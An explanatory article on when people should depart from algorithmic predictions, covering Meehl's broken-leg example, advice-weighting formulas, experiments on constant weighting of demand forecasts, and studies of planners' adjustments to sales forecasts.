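# How People Adjust Algorithmic Predictions in Ordinary and Unusual Cases

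## Adjusting an algorithm's prediction, and what makes a case unusual

People can now adjust many of the predictions that statistical models make. A model might predict how much of a product a shop will sell, how likely a patient is to have cancer, or whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, and a planner, doctor, or parole officer may then change that prediction. Psychologists and economists have long studied how much people trust such models overall. A narrower question is whether people know when to trust them, so that they leave a prediction alone when it is about right and change it when it is badly wrong.

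The standard example of an unusual case is the broken leg. It comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with simple formulas. In it, a formula is very good at predicting whether a certain man will go to the cinema in a given week. An observer then learns that the man has just broken his leg and is in a cast. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so its prediction is the same as in any other week, and a sensible observer will discard it.

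### When to depart from a formula

Meehl did not mean the example as a licence to overrule formulas freely. The evidence in his book favoured the formulas, and most later evidence has too. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, Bishop and Trout cite a survey by Grove and Meehl of 136 studies in which people and formulas predicted the same cases. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two did about equally well in 64, and people were more accurate in 8. Bishop and Trout argue from such results that if a formula is more reliable than a person, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so a person who keeps replacing its answers with her own will lose accuracy.

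The argument applies to the disagreements as a whole, so there may be exceptions among them. For example, if a formula and a parole officer each give a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases, they might disagree in 20, with the formula right in 14 of those. An officer who overrides the formula (rejects its recommendation) in all 20 gets 6 right, while one who never overrides it gets 14 right. If she could override it in only the 6 cases where she knew better, she would get all 20 right. The value of overriding therefore depends on how well people choose when to do it, and Bishop and Trout think that most people choose badly because they see more exceptions ("broken legs") than there are.

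Bishop and Trout's advice on adjusting a formula's prediction depends on how well a person understands why the formula works. They describe a rule for judging the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy score and a magnetic resonance image. Doctors understand why three of those four inputs predict the disease, and a doctor with a well-supported theory can sometimes improve on such a rule, particularly when the theory points to a cue that the rule omits. Another rule predicts whether a couple will report being happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. It predicts well, but nobody has a well-confirmed theory of why, so it is hard to say when it will fail. Even so, a psychologist who had built a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend conceded to Bishop and Trout that one should correct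 it if it gave a dead man any chance of reoffending. For less obvious cases, they quote Meehl, who wrote in 1957 that one should depart from a well-tested rule when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom".

Bishop and Trout recommend adding exceptions to the formula where this can be done simply, and they expect that a better rule will usually include whatever an expert knows that the old one left out. But they also quote Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who pointed out in 1989 that the range of events that might intervene is infinite. A statistician can add broken legs to the cinema formula once someone has noticed that they matter, but people will always learn of some exceptions, such as the man's newborn child or summons to jury service, before the formula includes them.

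### Measuring an adjustment

To measure how far people depart from an algorithm's prediction in the laboratory, many researchers use the judge-advisor procedure, usually citing Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A participant, the judge, first makes an *initial prediction* without help. She then sees the advice, which in the studies relevant here is an algorithm's prediction, and makes a *final prediction*. She can keep her initial prediction, adopt the algorithm's, or choose a different one.

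Two quantities come out of this. The *adjustment* is the final prediction minus the algorithm's prediction. The *weight on the algorithm* is the share of the distance from the initial prediction to the algorithm's prediction that the participant has travelled:

weight = (final − initial) / (algorithm − initial)

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the algorithm, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its prediction outright.

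In an experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the estimate, so her weight on the algorithm would be 9/20, or 0.45. Her adjustment, which is her final guess minus the estimate, would be 152 − 163, or −11 pounds.

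The ratio can be misleading when the initial prediction is close to the algorithm's. A participant who starts at 162 pounds, sees 163 and ends at 160 has a weight of −2, which is a poor measure of her opinion of the algorithm. Logg and colleagues followed common practice and set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the two predictions are the same, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero. The formula also requires an initial prediction, which a company's records may lack. If they contain only the algorithm's forecast and the planner's final one, a researcher can compute the adjustment but not the weight.

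How much weight *should* the algorithm get? If the person's errors and the algorithm's errors are independent, and neither party tends to guess too high or too low, elementary statistics gives the weight that minimises the expected squared error:

best weight = (person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (algorithm's error)²]

where each "error" is the typical size of a miss. When the two are equally accurate the best weight is 0.5. That matches the benchmark that Logg and colleagues cite for advice from one randomly chosen person, which a judge should simply average with her own opinion. (In practice people move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way.) Now let the person's typical error be 20 pounds. If the algorithm's is 5 pounds, the best weight is 400/425, or about 0.94. If the algorithm's is 40 pounds, the best weight falls to 400/2,000, or 0.2.

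An *ordinary case* is one in which the algorithm's prediction is close to the best available one, and an *exceptional case* is one in which it is far off, for whatever reason. *Over-adherence* means staying closer to the algorithm's prediction than accuracy warrants, and *under-adherence* means moving further from it than accuracy warrants. The same person can over-adhere in some cases and under-adhere in others.

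### What "unusual" can mean

People seldom know in advance how wrong an algorithm's prediction will be, but they can notice that a case looks unusual. A case may be unusual because it differs from the model's training data, which makes it an *out-of-distribution case*. It may also be unusual because the person has seen few cases like it, or because the person knows something about it that helps predict the outcome but that the algorithm does not use, which is called *private information*.

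A case can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is a twelve-item scale for predicting whether a violent offender will be violent again, and its developers worked mainly with patients at one Canadian psychiatric institution. Bishop and Trout knew of no test of it on violent criminals in India. An Indian psychiatrist who has assessed such men for twenty years might try the scale on one of them. The man is out-of-distribution for the scale but familiar to her, and she may know nothing useful about him that the twelve items leave out. A newly qualified doctor at the Canadian institution might have a first patient who closely resembles the people in the developers' data, though she has never met anyone like him. If a stroke paralysed him last week, she also has private information, as would a colleague with thirty years on the ward.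 Meehl's broken leg is private information too, even though the man's age and habits may be typical of the formula's data and everybody knows what a broken leg is.

The distinction matters because the three conditions change the best weight on the algorithm in different directions. Private information improves the person's own prediction, so the algorithm should get less weight. It should get more when the person is unfamiliar with the kind of case, because their prediction is then worse while the algorithm's is as good as before. The doctor on her first day should therefore rely on the scale more than her experienced colleague does, even though the patient may seem to her like just the sort of case in which a formula can't be trusted.

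Out-of-distribution cases are harder to judge because both the algorithm and the person may do worse. Bishop and Trout discuss the Indian example for this reason. They argue that the scale should be compared with unaided human judgement in the new setting, and that showing it has lost some accuracy doesn't settle which is better. They would bet on the scale, because later tests had found it reliable for offenders who were not psychiatric patients and for criminals in the United States. Those cases were out-of-distribution but turned out to be ordinary. Their bet depends on that record, however. Bishop and Trout themselves distrust a rule that hasn't been tested on a variety of populations, and when the stakes are high and there is time, they would first test it against experts on the new cases.

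Experiments on how people adjust predictions differ in which of these three they vary. Some give participants a fact that the model lacks, while others give the model a kind of case that was absent from its training data. A finding about one does not necessarily apply to another.

### What "the same adjustment" can mean

Anyone who says that people treat ordinary and exceptional cases alike must also say what those people hold constant. Suppose a model forecasts that a cinema will sell 200 tickets for its small screen and 1,000 for its large one. The manager might take 20 tickets off each forecast, which is 10 per cent of the first and 2 per cent of the second. She might instead take 10 per cent off each, which is 20 tickets and 100. Or she might give the model the same weight both times, so the size of each adjustment would depend on what she had predicted before she saw the forecast.

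This last possibility is the easiest to misread. Rearranging the formula for the weight gives

adjustment = (1 − weight) × (initial − algorithm)

so that, with a fixed weight, the adjustment grows in proportion to the disagreement. Take two Thursdays on the small screen, with a forecast of 200 tickets for each. On the first Thursday nothing special is happening, and the manager's initial prediction is 190. On the second, she knows that the council will close the street outside, and her initial prediction is 100. She gives the model a weight of 0.6 both times.

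| | Algorithm | Initial | Final | Adjustment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Thursday | 200 | 190 | 196 | −4 | 0.6 |
| Street closed | 200 | 100 | 160 | −40 | 0.6 |

The manager trusts the model equally on both evenings. One correction is ten times the other because her initial predictions differ, so the corrections alone could wrongly suggest that her trust in the model changed. If 100 people turn up on the evening of the closure, her final prediction is still 60 tickets too high. Putting the same weight on the algorithm in every case is *constant weighting*, which researchers call naïve advice weighting.

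It is also possible to make the reverse mistake and treat equal adjustments as equal weight on the model. If the manager had taken 4 tickets off both forecasts, her adjustments would have looked uniform, but her weight on the model would have risen from 0.6 to 0.96 on the one evening when she had good reason to lower it.

### Why average trust does not settle the matter

Much of the best-known research in this area asks whether people trust algorithms too little or too much, and it has produced findings that seem opposed. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* reported five studies in which people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and make mistakes, became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Logg and colleagues found what they named algorithm appreciation. All 202 participants in their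 photograph experiment saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, but those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. These results conflict less than they seem to, because it was seeing the model's errors that put people off in the earlier studies. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in those studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human.

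Neither design could show whether people distinguish between cases. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants predicted how well business-school students had done. Each participant made a single choice of whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for all ten upcoming students, so they could not use the model for some students and not others. In the photograph experiment, each participant judged only one photograph. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) later looked more closely at why people differ in their overall reliance on algorithms. Participants decided, in sets of 24 rounds, whether to invest with human or algorithmic fund managers whose returns were nearly identical. Some people favoured the algorithms because they expected better results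 from them, others because they required less of an algorithm before they would invest, and the two tendencies were unrelated. These findings help explain a person's general reliance on algorithms, but not whether she relies on them in the right cases.

An average can completely hide the difference. In the cinema example, suppose the model predicts 200 ticket sales for each of two evenings, and three managers each predict 120 for both. 200 people come on the ordinary evening and 120 on the exceptional one.

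| | Weight, ordinary evening | Weight, exceptional evening | Average weight | Error on each evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 tickets |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 tickets |
| Clara | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 80 tickets |

Anna, Ben and Clara trust the model equally on average. Anna is never wrong, Clara does almost as badly as possible, and Ben, who uses constant weighting, performs halfway between them.

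How much people trust algorithms on average still affects their accuracy. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. When exceptional cases are rare, generally following the algorithm achieves most of the possible improvement in accuracy. Suppose the cinema has nine ordinary evenings for each exceptional one, with the same predictions and attendances as before. A manager who gives the model a weight of 0.5 every time misses by 40 tickets on average, while one who always adopts its forecasts misses by 8. Overriding the model only on the exceptional evening would reduce the average error from 8 to 0, but overriding it only on one of the ordinary evenings would double the error to 16.

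## Demand forecasts for ordinary and exceptional products

Real people may behave rather like Ben, the fictional cinema manager who gave the model half the weight on both evenings. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm that was almost right about some products and badly wrong about others. The researchers suspected that people give the algorithm the same weight for every product, even when they know something important that the algorithm does not use.

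### Two features, one of them private

In their first experiment, demand for each product came from a formula:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + noise

A and B are features of the product, and the noise is a random amount that nobody can predict. Participants could see both features, but the algorithm used only A, so B was the participants' private information.

An algorithm that does not use B has to treat every product as though B had its usual value. Suppose that value is 100. For a product with an A of 50, the algorithm would predict 131 + 80 + 75 = 286 units, whatever the product's actual B. If B is really 106, expected demand is 290.5 units and the prediction is only 4.5 units too low. If B is 200, expected demand is 361 units and the prediction is 75 units too low.

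In the experiment, the algorithm's typical error was about 4.5 units on ordinary products, for which B mattered little, and about 75 on exceptional products, for which B mattered a lot. The exceptional products resemble Meehl's broken leg because the person knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. They are harder to deal with, though, because a broken leg settles whether the man will go to the cinema, whereas a participant who sees a high value of B knows only that she should raise the prediction and must work out by how much.

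Balakrishnan and colleagues divided 359 participants into three groups. One group saw only ordinary products, another only exceptional products, and the third an equal mixture. For each product, participants made an initial prediction, saw the algorithm's prediction, and then made a final one.

Participants who see only ordinary products should rely heavily on the algorithm, and those who see only exceptional products should give it little weight. Both groups can use the same weight for every product, so they show what people do when they don't have to tell the two kinds apart. Participants in the mixed group do have to tell them apart. If they can, they should give the algorithm roughly the same weight for each kind of product as the group that sees only that kind.

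### What the mixed group did

Participants who saw only exceptional products put clearly less weight on the algorithm than those who saw only ordinary ones. People can therefore adapt to a poor algorithm, at least when it is consistently poor. But among participants who saw both kinds of product, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight put on the algorithm for each kind.

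The mixed group was also less accurate, with errors 20 to 61 per cent higher than those of people who saw only one kind of product. This range appears in both the working paper and the published version. Only the other products in the set differed. An ordinary product was no harder to predict from A and B when it came after an exceptional one, and the algorithm predicted it just as well.

Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the same people relied on the algorithm too much for exceptional products, where B was valuable, and too little for ordinary ones, where it was not. These are the over-adherence and under-adherence described in the previous section.

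### Constant and case-by-case weights

The hypothesis is easiest to state by turning the formula for the weight round:

final = w × algorithm + (1 − w) × initial

Here w is the weight a person gives the algorithm's forecast. A person using constant weighting keeps w the same for every product, while someone who weights case by case chooses w for each product after looking at its features.

The best case-by-case weights are always at least as accurate as the best constant weight, because someone who chooses a weight for each product can still choose the same one every time. The two approaches tie when the best weight is the same for every product. This guarantee applies only to people who choose their weights well. Clara, the manager who followed the model on the wrong evening, varied her weights and did much worse than Ben, who kept his constant.

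A more general model shows that a lot can depend on matching the weights to the cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into types and give the person and the algorithm each an average loss (a measure of error) for every type. They assume that when the two work together, their loss on each type lies between the person's and the algorithm's, at a point that depends on the weight.

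In one example, a doctor uses an algorithm to help predict disease from the medical records of two equally common types of patient. The doctor's loss is 1.15 on the first type and 0.35 on the second, while the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm is better on average, with a loss of 0.5 against the doctor's 0.75. If the doctor gives the algorithm a weight of 0.75 on the first type and 0.25 on the second, the average loss falls to 0.45, lower than either could achieve alone. Giving the algorithm the same average weight, but a constant 0.5 for every patient, would produce an average loss of 0.625.

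In another of their examples, the doctor and the algorithm have the same average losses as before, but the doctor reverses the weights, giving the algorithm 0.1 where it is better and 0.9 where it is worse. The average loss is then 0.79, so the doctor would have done slightly better without the algorithm.

In this model, using the same weight w for every type of case cannot beat the better of the two parties. The combined loss is then a weighted average of the doctor's overall loss and the algorithm's, so it cannot be lower than the lower of the two. This result depends on Donahue and colleagues' assumption that a doctor's overestimate and an algorithm's underestimate never partly cancel out within a type of case. Such cancelling is common with numerical predictions, so a constant weight has some value there, though usually less than people could get by choosing weights case by case. Donahue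 and colleagues also found that a person and an algorithm together can more easily outperform either alone when their losses vary a lot between types of case. The algorithm's losses varied widely in the demand experiment, where its typical error was 4.5 on one kind of product and 75 on the other.

### What a single weight costs

An example with invented numbers shows how constant weighting makes predictions less accurate. Suppose an algorithm misses by 4 units on ordinary products and by 75 on exceptional ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A person's initial predictions are right on average, but her errors have a standard deviation of 30 units on both kinds of product and are independent of the algorithm's.

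The formula for the best weight from the previous section then gives:

- ordinary products: 30² / (30² + 4²) = 900 / 916 ≈ 0.98
- exceptional products: 30² / (30² + 75²) = 900 / 6,525 ≈ 0.14

She should therefore rely almost entirely on the algorithm's prediction for an ordinary product and almost ignore it for an exceptional one. If she does, her typical error is about 4 units for the ordinary product and about 28 units for the exceptional one.

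If she must use one weight for both kinds of product, the algorithm's squared error in the formula becomes the average of the two, (16 + 5,625) / 2 = 2,820.5. The best single weight is then 900 / 3,720.5, or about 0.24, and her typical errors are about 23 for ordinary products and 29 for exceptional ones. The table compares these two approaches with some others. Each figure is the square root of the average squared error, in units of demand.

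| Weight on the algorithm | Ordinary products | Exceptional products | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (adopt its prediction) | 4 | 75 | 53 |
| Always 0 (ignore it) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always 0.5 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Always 0.24 (best single weight) | 23 | 29 | 26 |
| 0.7 if ordinary, 0.3 if exceptional | 9 | 31 | 23 |
| 0.98 if ordinary, 0.14 if exceptional | 4 | 28 | 20 |

Compared with ignoring the algorithm, the best single weight reduces the error from 30 to 26, while the best separate weights reduce it to 20. A constant weight therefore achieves less than half of the possible reduction.

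Almost nine-tenths of the additional squared error comes from the ordinary products, where the error rises from 4 to 23. On exceptional products, it rises only from 28 to 29. The main harm of constant weighting in this example is that the person barely benefits from the algorithm when it is right, because she has protected herself so thoroughly against following it when it is badly wrong.

Why does the compromise favour the exceptional products? When the errors are independent, the cost of using the wrong weight is

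extra squared error = (person's error² + algorithm's error²) × (weight used − best weight)²

The first bracket is the average squared distance between the two predictions, which is 916 for ordinary products and 6,525 for exceptional ones. A small mistake in the weight hardly matters when the person and the algorithm almost agree, because any mixture of their predictions gives nearly the same answer, but it increases the error much more when they are far apart. The best single weight is therefore close to the best weight for the exceptional products and suits the ordinary products badly.

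The table also shows that averaging the two forecasts, which is usually sensible when the advice comes from another person, can work poorly here. A person who always gives the algorithm's forecast a weight of 0.5 is no more accurate than if she had ignored it. Averaging works well when the person and the algorithm are about equally accurate, which is never the case in this example.

People do not need precise weights to benefit from sorting the products. Much of the earlier theory of advice compared averaging the two estimates with choosing the one that seemed better. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, point out that this comparison omits the weighted averages that judges often form themselves. In the example, a person who uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is far from the best weights of 0.98 and 0.14, but her typical error is still 23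 overall, compared with 26 for the best constant weight. By the formula above, her weights can miss the best ones by up to about 0.28 on both kinds of product before she would do better with the best constant weight. However, she does have to tell the two kinds of product apart. If she swapped the best weights, her errors would be about 26 and 74.

### Answers outside the two predictions

A weighted average of two predictions always lies between them, so even well-chosen weights cannot produce the best answer when it lies outside that range. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that more than 82 per cent of final predictions lay between the participant's initial prediction and the algorithm's, although the best answer lay there for fewer than 55 per cent of products.

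This can go wrong for the product in the earlier illustration. The algorithm predicts 286 units, B is 100 above its usual value, and expected demand is 361. Suppose that a participant correctly judges that the high value of B adds 75 units, but underestimates the effect of A. She would have predicted 255 units without B, so her initial prediction is 255 + 75 = 330. Because the algorithm ignores B and she underestimates A, both predictions are too low, and no average of them can reach 361. With a weight of 0.3 on the algorithm, she would end at about 317, which is further from expected demand than her initial prediction.

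She could have got the right answer, 361, by adding her 75 for B to the algorithm's 286. The algorithm handles A well and she handles B well, so this sum leaves out her own reading of A, which was the weak part of her prediction.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), compares asking people for a direct forecast with asking them only how far the algorithm's forecast should move because of their private information. Under the paper's assumptions, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions if people are inconsistent, meaning that they do not always draw the same conclusion from the same information. A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well either way. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory.

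When a person makes a direct forecast, she introduces random errors in using both the information the algorithm already has and her private information. When she only adjusts the algorithm's forecast, she avoids the first kind of error but not the second. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for an adjustment therefore helps more when the first kind of error is larger and less when the second is larger.

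Suppose the forecaster's typical error of 30 units in the illustration combines two independent errors, 24 from misreading A and 18 from misreading B (24² + 18² = 30²). On exceptional products, her error was still 28 even with the best weight on the algorithm. If she instead adds her estimate of B's effect to the algorithm's prediction, only the error of 18 and the algorithm's small error from other causes remain. On ordinary products, this is safe only if she recognises that B is close to its usual value and so barely adjusts the prediction. If her estimates of B's effect were just as erratic on those products, the error would rise from 4 to about 18.

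A final prediction between the person's own and the algorithm's can still be reasonable. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, both predictions will fall on the same side of the right answer half the time. But someone who knows only the two numbers cannot tell when this has happened or on which side the answer lies, so her best policy is to choose a prediction between them. The best weights of 0.98 and 0.14 both produce such a prediction. By this standard, the figure of under 55 per cent is roughly what one would expect, and it does not by itself show that participants reasoned badly. Their reasoning is open to criticism because they could also see B, and so knew more than the two numbers.

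There is another reason to go outside the interval, which is that the two sets of errors may not be independent. A participant who notices B but underestimates its effect will be too low whenever B is high, and so will the algorithm. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight is

best weight = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

where h is the person's typical error and a the algorithm's. When r is 0, this is the same as the earlier formula. With a correlation of 0.5 and the error sizes from the illustration, the best weight is about 1.06 for ordinary products and −0.05 for exceptional ones. For an exceptional product, the person should therefore move slightly away from the algorithm, past her own initial prediction. For an ordinary one she should go slightly past the algorithm's.

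Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) later studied this problem in a more general model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person with private information receives a recommendation from an AI system and may combine the two imperfectly. Whether the recommendation helps her depends partly on how much it adds to what she already knows. If she overlooks the overlap between the recommendation and her own information, which they call correlation neglect, she will treat agreement with the system as stronger evidence than it is. In the demand experiment, both the participants and the algorithm used A, so a participant would have made this mistake if she thought the algorithm's prediction independently confirmed her reading of A.

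### How far the result supports constant weighting

The experiment gives good evidence that people differentiate too little between ordinary and exceptional products when the two are mixed together. It gives weaker evidence that they use exactly the same weight for both, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and the mixed group had only about 120 people if the three groups were of similar size.

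In the next experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants who received no special help gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.37 on ordinary products and 0.28 on exceptional ones. This suggests that people adjust their weights in the right direction, but only slightly. In the illustration, those weights would produce typical errors of about 19 on ordinary products and 30 on exceptional ones, or 25 overall. The overall error would be 26 with the best constant weight and 20 with the best separate weights, so people who adjust this little get only about a sixth of the possible benefit.

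The published abstract describes people as "biased toward" constant weighting. The research team makes a stronger claim in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, an article for INFORMS, a professional society of operations researchers. The article calls constant weighting a widespread pitfall and reports that people tend to use a constant weighted average "unless explicitly prompted". The abstract's wording fits the evidence better, because the weights differed (0.37 and 0.28) even without such a prompt.

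The way researchers calculate the weights can also hide some of the distinctions that people make. Balakrishnan and colleagues, like Logg and colleagues, cut the weights off at 0 and 1. The participant in the earlier example initially predicted 330 when the algorithm predicted 286. If she moves to 361, the right answer, her weight is (361 − 330) / (286 − 330), or about −0.7, which the researchers record as 0. If she stays at 330, her weight is also 0. Someone who used B perfectly therefore gets the same recorded weight as someone who merely ignored the algorithm. Under 18 per cent of final predictions fell outside the interval, so the cutoff is unlikely to account for the whole result. But on exceptional products, those may be the predictions in which people used their private information best.

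The comparison between the groups is also open to doubt, because participants who saw only one kind of product had less to learn. Those in the exceptional-only group could decide that the algorithm was bad and put less weight on it without understanding that B was the reason. Those in the mixed group had to discover, within 20 products, that the algorithm was reliable only when B was close to its usual value. They may have used similar weights for both kinds of product because they had not yet worked out this pattern, and with more practice they might have begun to distinguish between them. They may also not have realised that the algorithm ignored B, since people in the second experiment did better when they learned which features it used.

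The same difference in difficulty affects the figure of 20 to 61 per cent. A harder learning task could have made the mixed group's initial predictions worse, which would raise its final errors even if everyone weighted the algorithm perfectly. The figure compares the groups' final errors, so it includes any such effect and may overstate how much error constant weighting alone adds. In the illustration, where the person's initial predictions are equally good throughout, replacing the best separate weights with the best single weight raises the overall error by 31 per cent. That is within the experimental range, but the agreement means little because the personal error of 30 units is an assumption and real participants did not use the best single weight.

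Finally, exceptional products made up half of the mixture, but broken legs and most other cases in which people are supposed to override a formula are rare. The share of exceptional products affects both the best single weight and which products people lose accuracy on. The next table repeats the illustration with fewer exceptional products.

| Share of exceptional products | Best single weight | Error on ordinary products | Error on exceptional products | Overall error, single weight | Overall error, best separate weights | Overall error, always adopting the algorithm |
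|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.24 | 23 | 29 | 26 | 20 | 53 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.61 | 12 | 47 | 19 | 10 | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.93 | 4 | 69 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

As exceptional products become rarer, the best single weight on the algorithm's forecast approaches 1, and a larger share of the additional squared error from using a single weight comes from the exceptional products. They account for more than half of it when one product in ten is exceptional, and over 90 per cent when one in a hundred is. A person using the best single weight would then be almost as accurate as possible on ordinary products but would repeat nearly all of the algorithm's mistake on each exceptional one.

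The experiment cannot show whether people would behave this way. After a long run of ordinary products, an unusual value of B might stand out, and someone might notice it more readily than the participants did. Or she might be so used to accepting the algorithm's predictions that she accepts this one too. Participants who saw exceptional products half the time had little chance to react in either way.

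## Sales forecasts before promotions and other special events

Companies that make or sell consumer goods use software to forecast a product's sales from its past sales, often by exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives the most recent ones the most weight. This works well while sales follow a regular pattern, but the forecast doesn't account for a half-price offer planned for March. The company's demand planners usually know about the offer and can change the forecast before anyone orders stock. Researchers have studied these changes since the 1980s, so this is some of the oldest evidence on whether people know when to depart from a statistical prediction.

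### Regular sales and special events in the laboratory

Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, asked participants to forecast time series in which special events, such as promotions, occasionally disrupted a regular pattern. They varied the complexity of the pattern, how much random noise the series contained, how noticeable the cue to an event was, and how well the cue predicted the event's effect. They also varied whether participants saw a statistical forecast and how it was presented.

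The statistical forecast improved people's predictions in some conditions. But people changed it in ordinary periods, when it was highly reliable, and ignored it in periods with special events, when it would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

Suppose a shop sells about 100 jars of coffee in a normal week, give or take 10, and a promotion adds about 60. The software forecasts 100 every week. A good planner would keep that forecast in a normal week and raise it to 160 for the promotion. The participants behaved more like a planner who raises the forecast to 108 in a normal week because the last two weeks were good, and who guesses total sales for the promotion without using the software's forecast.

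People still buy coffee for the usual reasons during a promotion, so the forecast of 100 remains useful and the planner only needs to estimate the extra 60. Similarly, participants in the demand experiment only needed to add the effect of feature B. Ignoring the forecast altogether is the right approach in exceptional cases like Meehl's broken leg, but not in the promotion week.

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) tested three simple ways to improve how people use statistical forecasts. One made the statistical forecast the default, so participants had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for each change. Both led people to use the forecast better and made their predictions more accurate. The third, which asked for an adjustment to the forecast instead of a revised forecast, was less successful.

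That last result seems to conflict with the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which asking for adjustments helped. The difference may be that they asked how far people's private information should move the forecast, and someone with no such information can answer "not at all". Having to write down a reason might also discourage a planner from adding 8 jars after two good weeks, while a general request for an adjustment may not.

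### Planners at four companies

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a large retailer. At three of the four companies, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

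An earlier working paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), covers 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 products. For each forecast, the researchers had the software's prediction, the final prediction and the actual sales. Planners had changed 19 per cent of the forecasts overall, but the rate varied widely between companies. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of theirs. The retailer, which supplied most of the records, changed 8 per cent in one product group and 14 per cent in another.

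The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales. The researchers trimmed the most extreme values, but a few huge misses can still raise the mean a lot while barely affecting the median.

| | Forecasts | Mean error, software | Mean error, final | Median error, software | Median error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 3,174 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
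| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 50,427 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' planners could tell to some extent which forecasts needed changing. The software's median error was about 14 per cent where they left its forecast alone and about 20 per cent where they changed it. They also tended to adjust in the right direction, since the forecasts they raised had typically been too low and the ones they lowered too high. The retailer's planners picked the right forecasts to lower, but the ones they raised had typically been neither too high nor too low.

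Planners also overlooked some exceptional cases. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unchanged had a low median error but a mean error of 60.5 per cent, so some must have been very wrong. Predicting that each product would sell as much as in the previous month would have reduced the mean error to 37.5 per cent. Fildes and colleagues suggest that in a limited number of cases, planners did not change the forecast even though the latest sales figures gave them good reason to.

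### Small and large adjustments

Whether small adjustments do harm and large ones help depends largely on how often planners get the direction right. An adjustment in the right direction improves a forecast if it is less than twice as large as it should be. For example, if the software forecasts 100 jars and 140 are sold, raising the forecast to anything below 180 reduces the error. An adjustment in the wrong direction always increases the error by the full size of the adjustment.

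Fildes and colleagues measured each adjustment as a percentage of the software's forecast, then divided the adjustments into a smaller and a larger half. The larger adjustments were more often in the right direction.

| Share in the right direction | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
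| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Suppose a planner raises forecasts of 1,000 units by 50 and is right to raise them 55 per cent of the time. If she never raises a forecast too far when she is right, she reduces the error by 50 units in 55 cases out of 100 and increases it by 50 in the other 45, so the error falls by only 5 units on average. With the retailer's rate of 36 per cent, the error would rise by 14 units on average. If she instead lowers forecasts by 300 units and is right 79 per cent of the time, the error falls by 174 units on average, again provided that she never goes too far when she is right.

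Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think that large adjustments are more often right because planners are likely to make them only when they have reliable information about an important event, since senior managers may notice if a large adjustment goes wrong. They think that small adjustments often come from planners who are hedging because their information is unreliable, or who want to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in forecast review meetings change fewer forecasts as they tire, so some adjustments may depend more on a product's place on the agenda than on the product itself.

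People may also see patterns in random movements. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making unnecessary adjustments even though a display showed that this was making them less accurate and costing them money.

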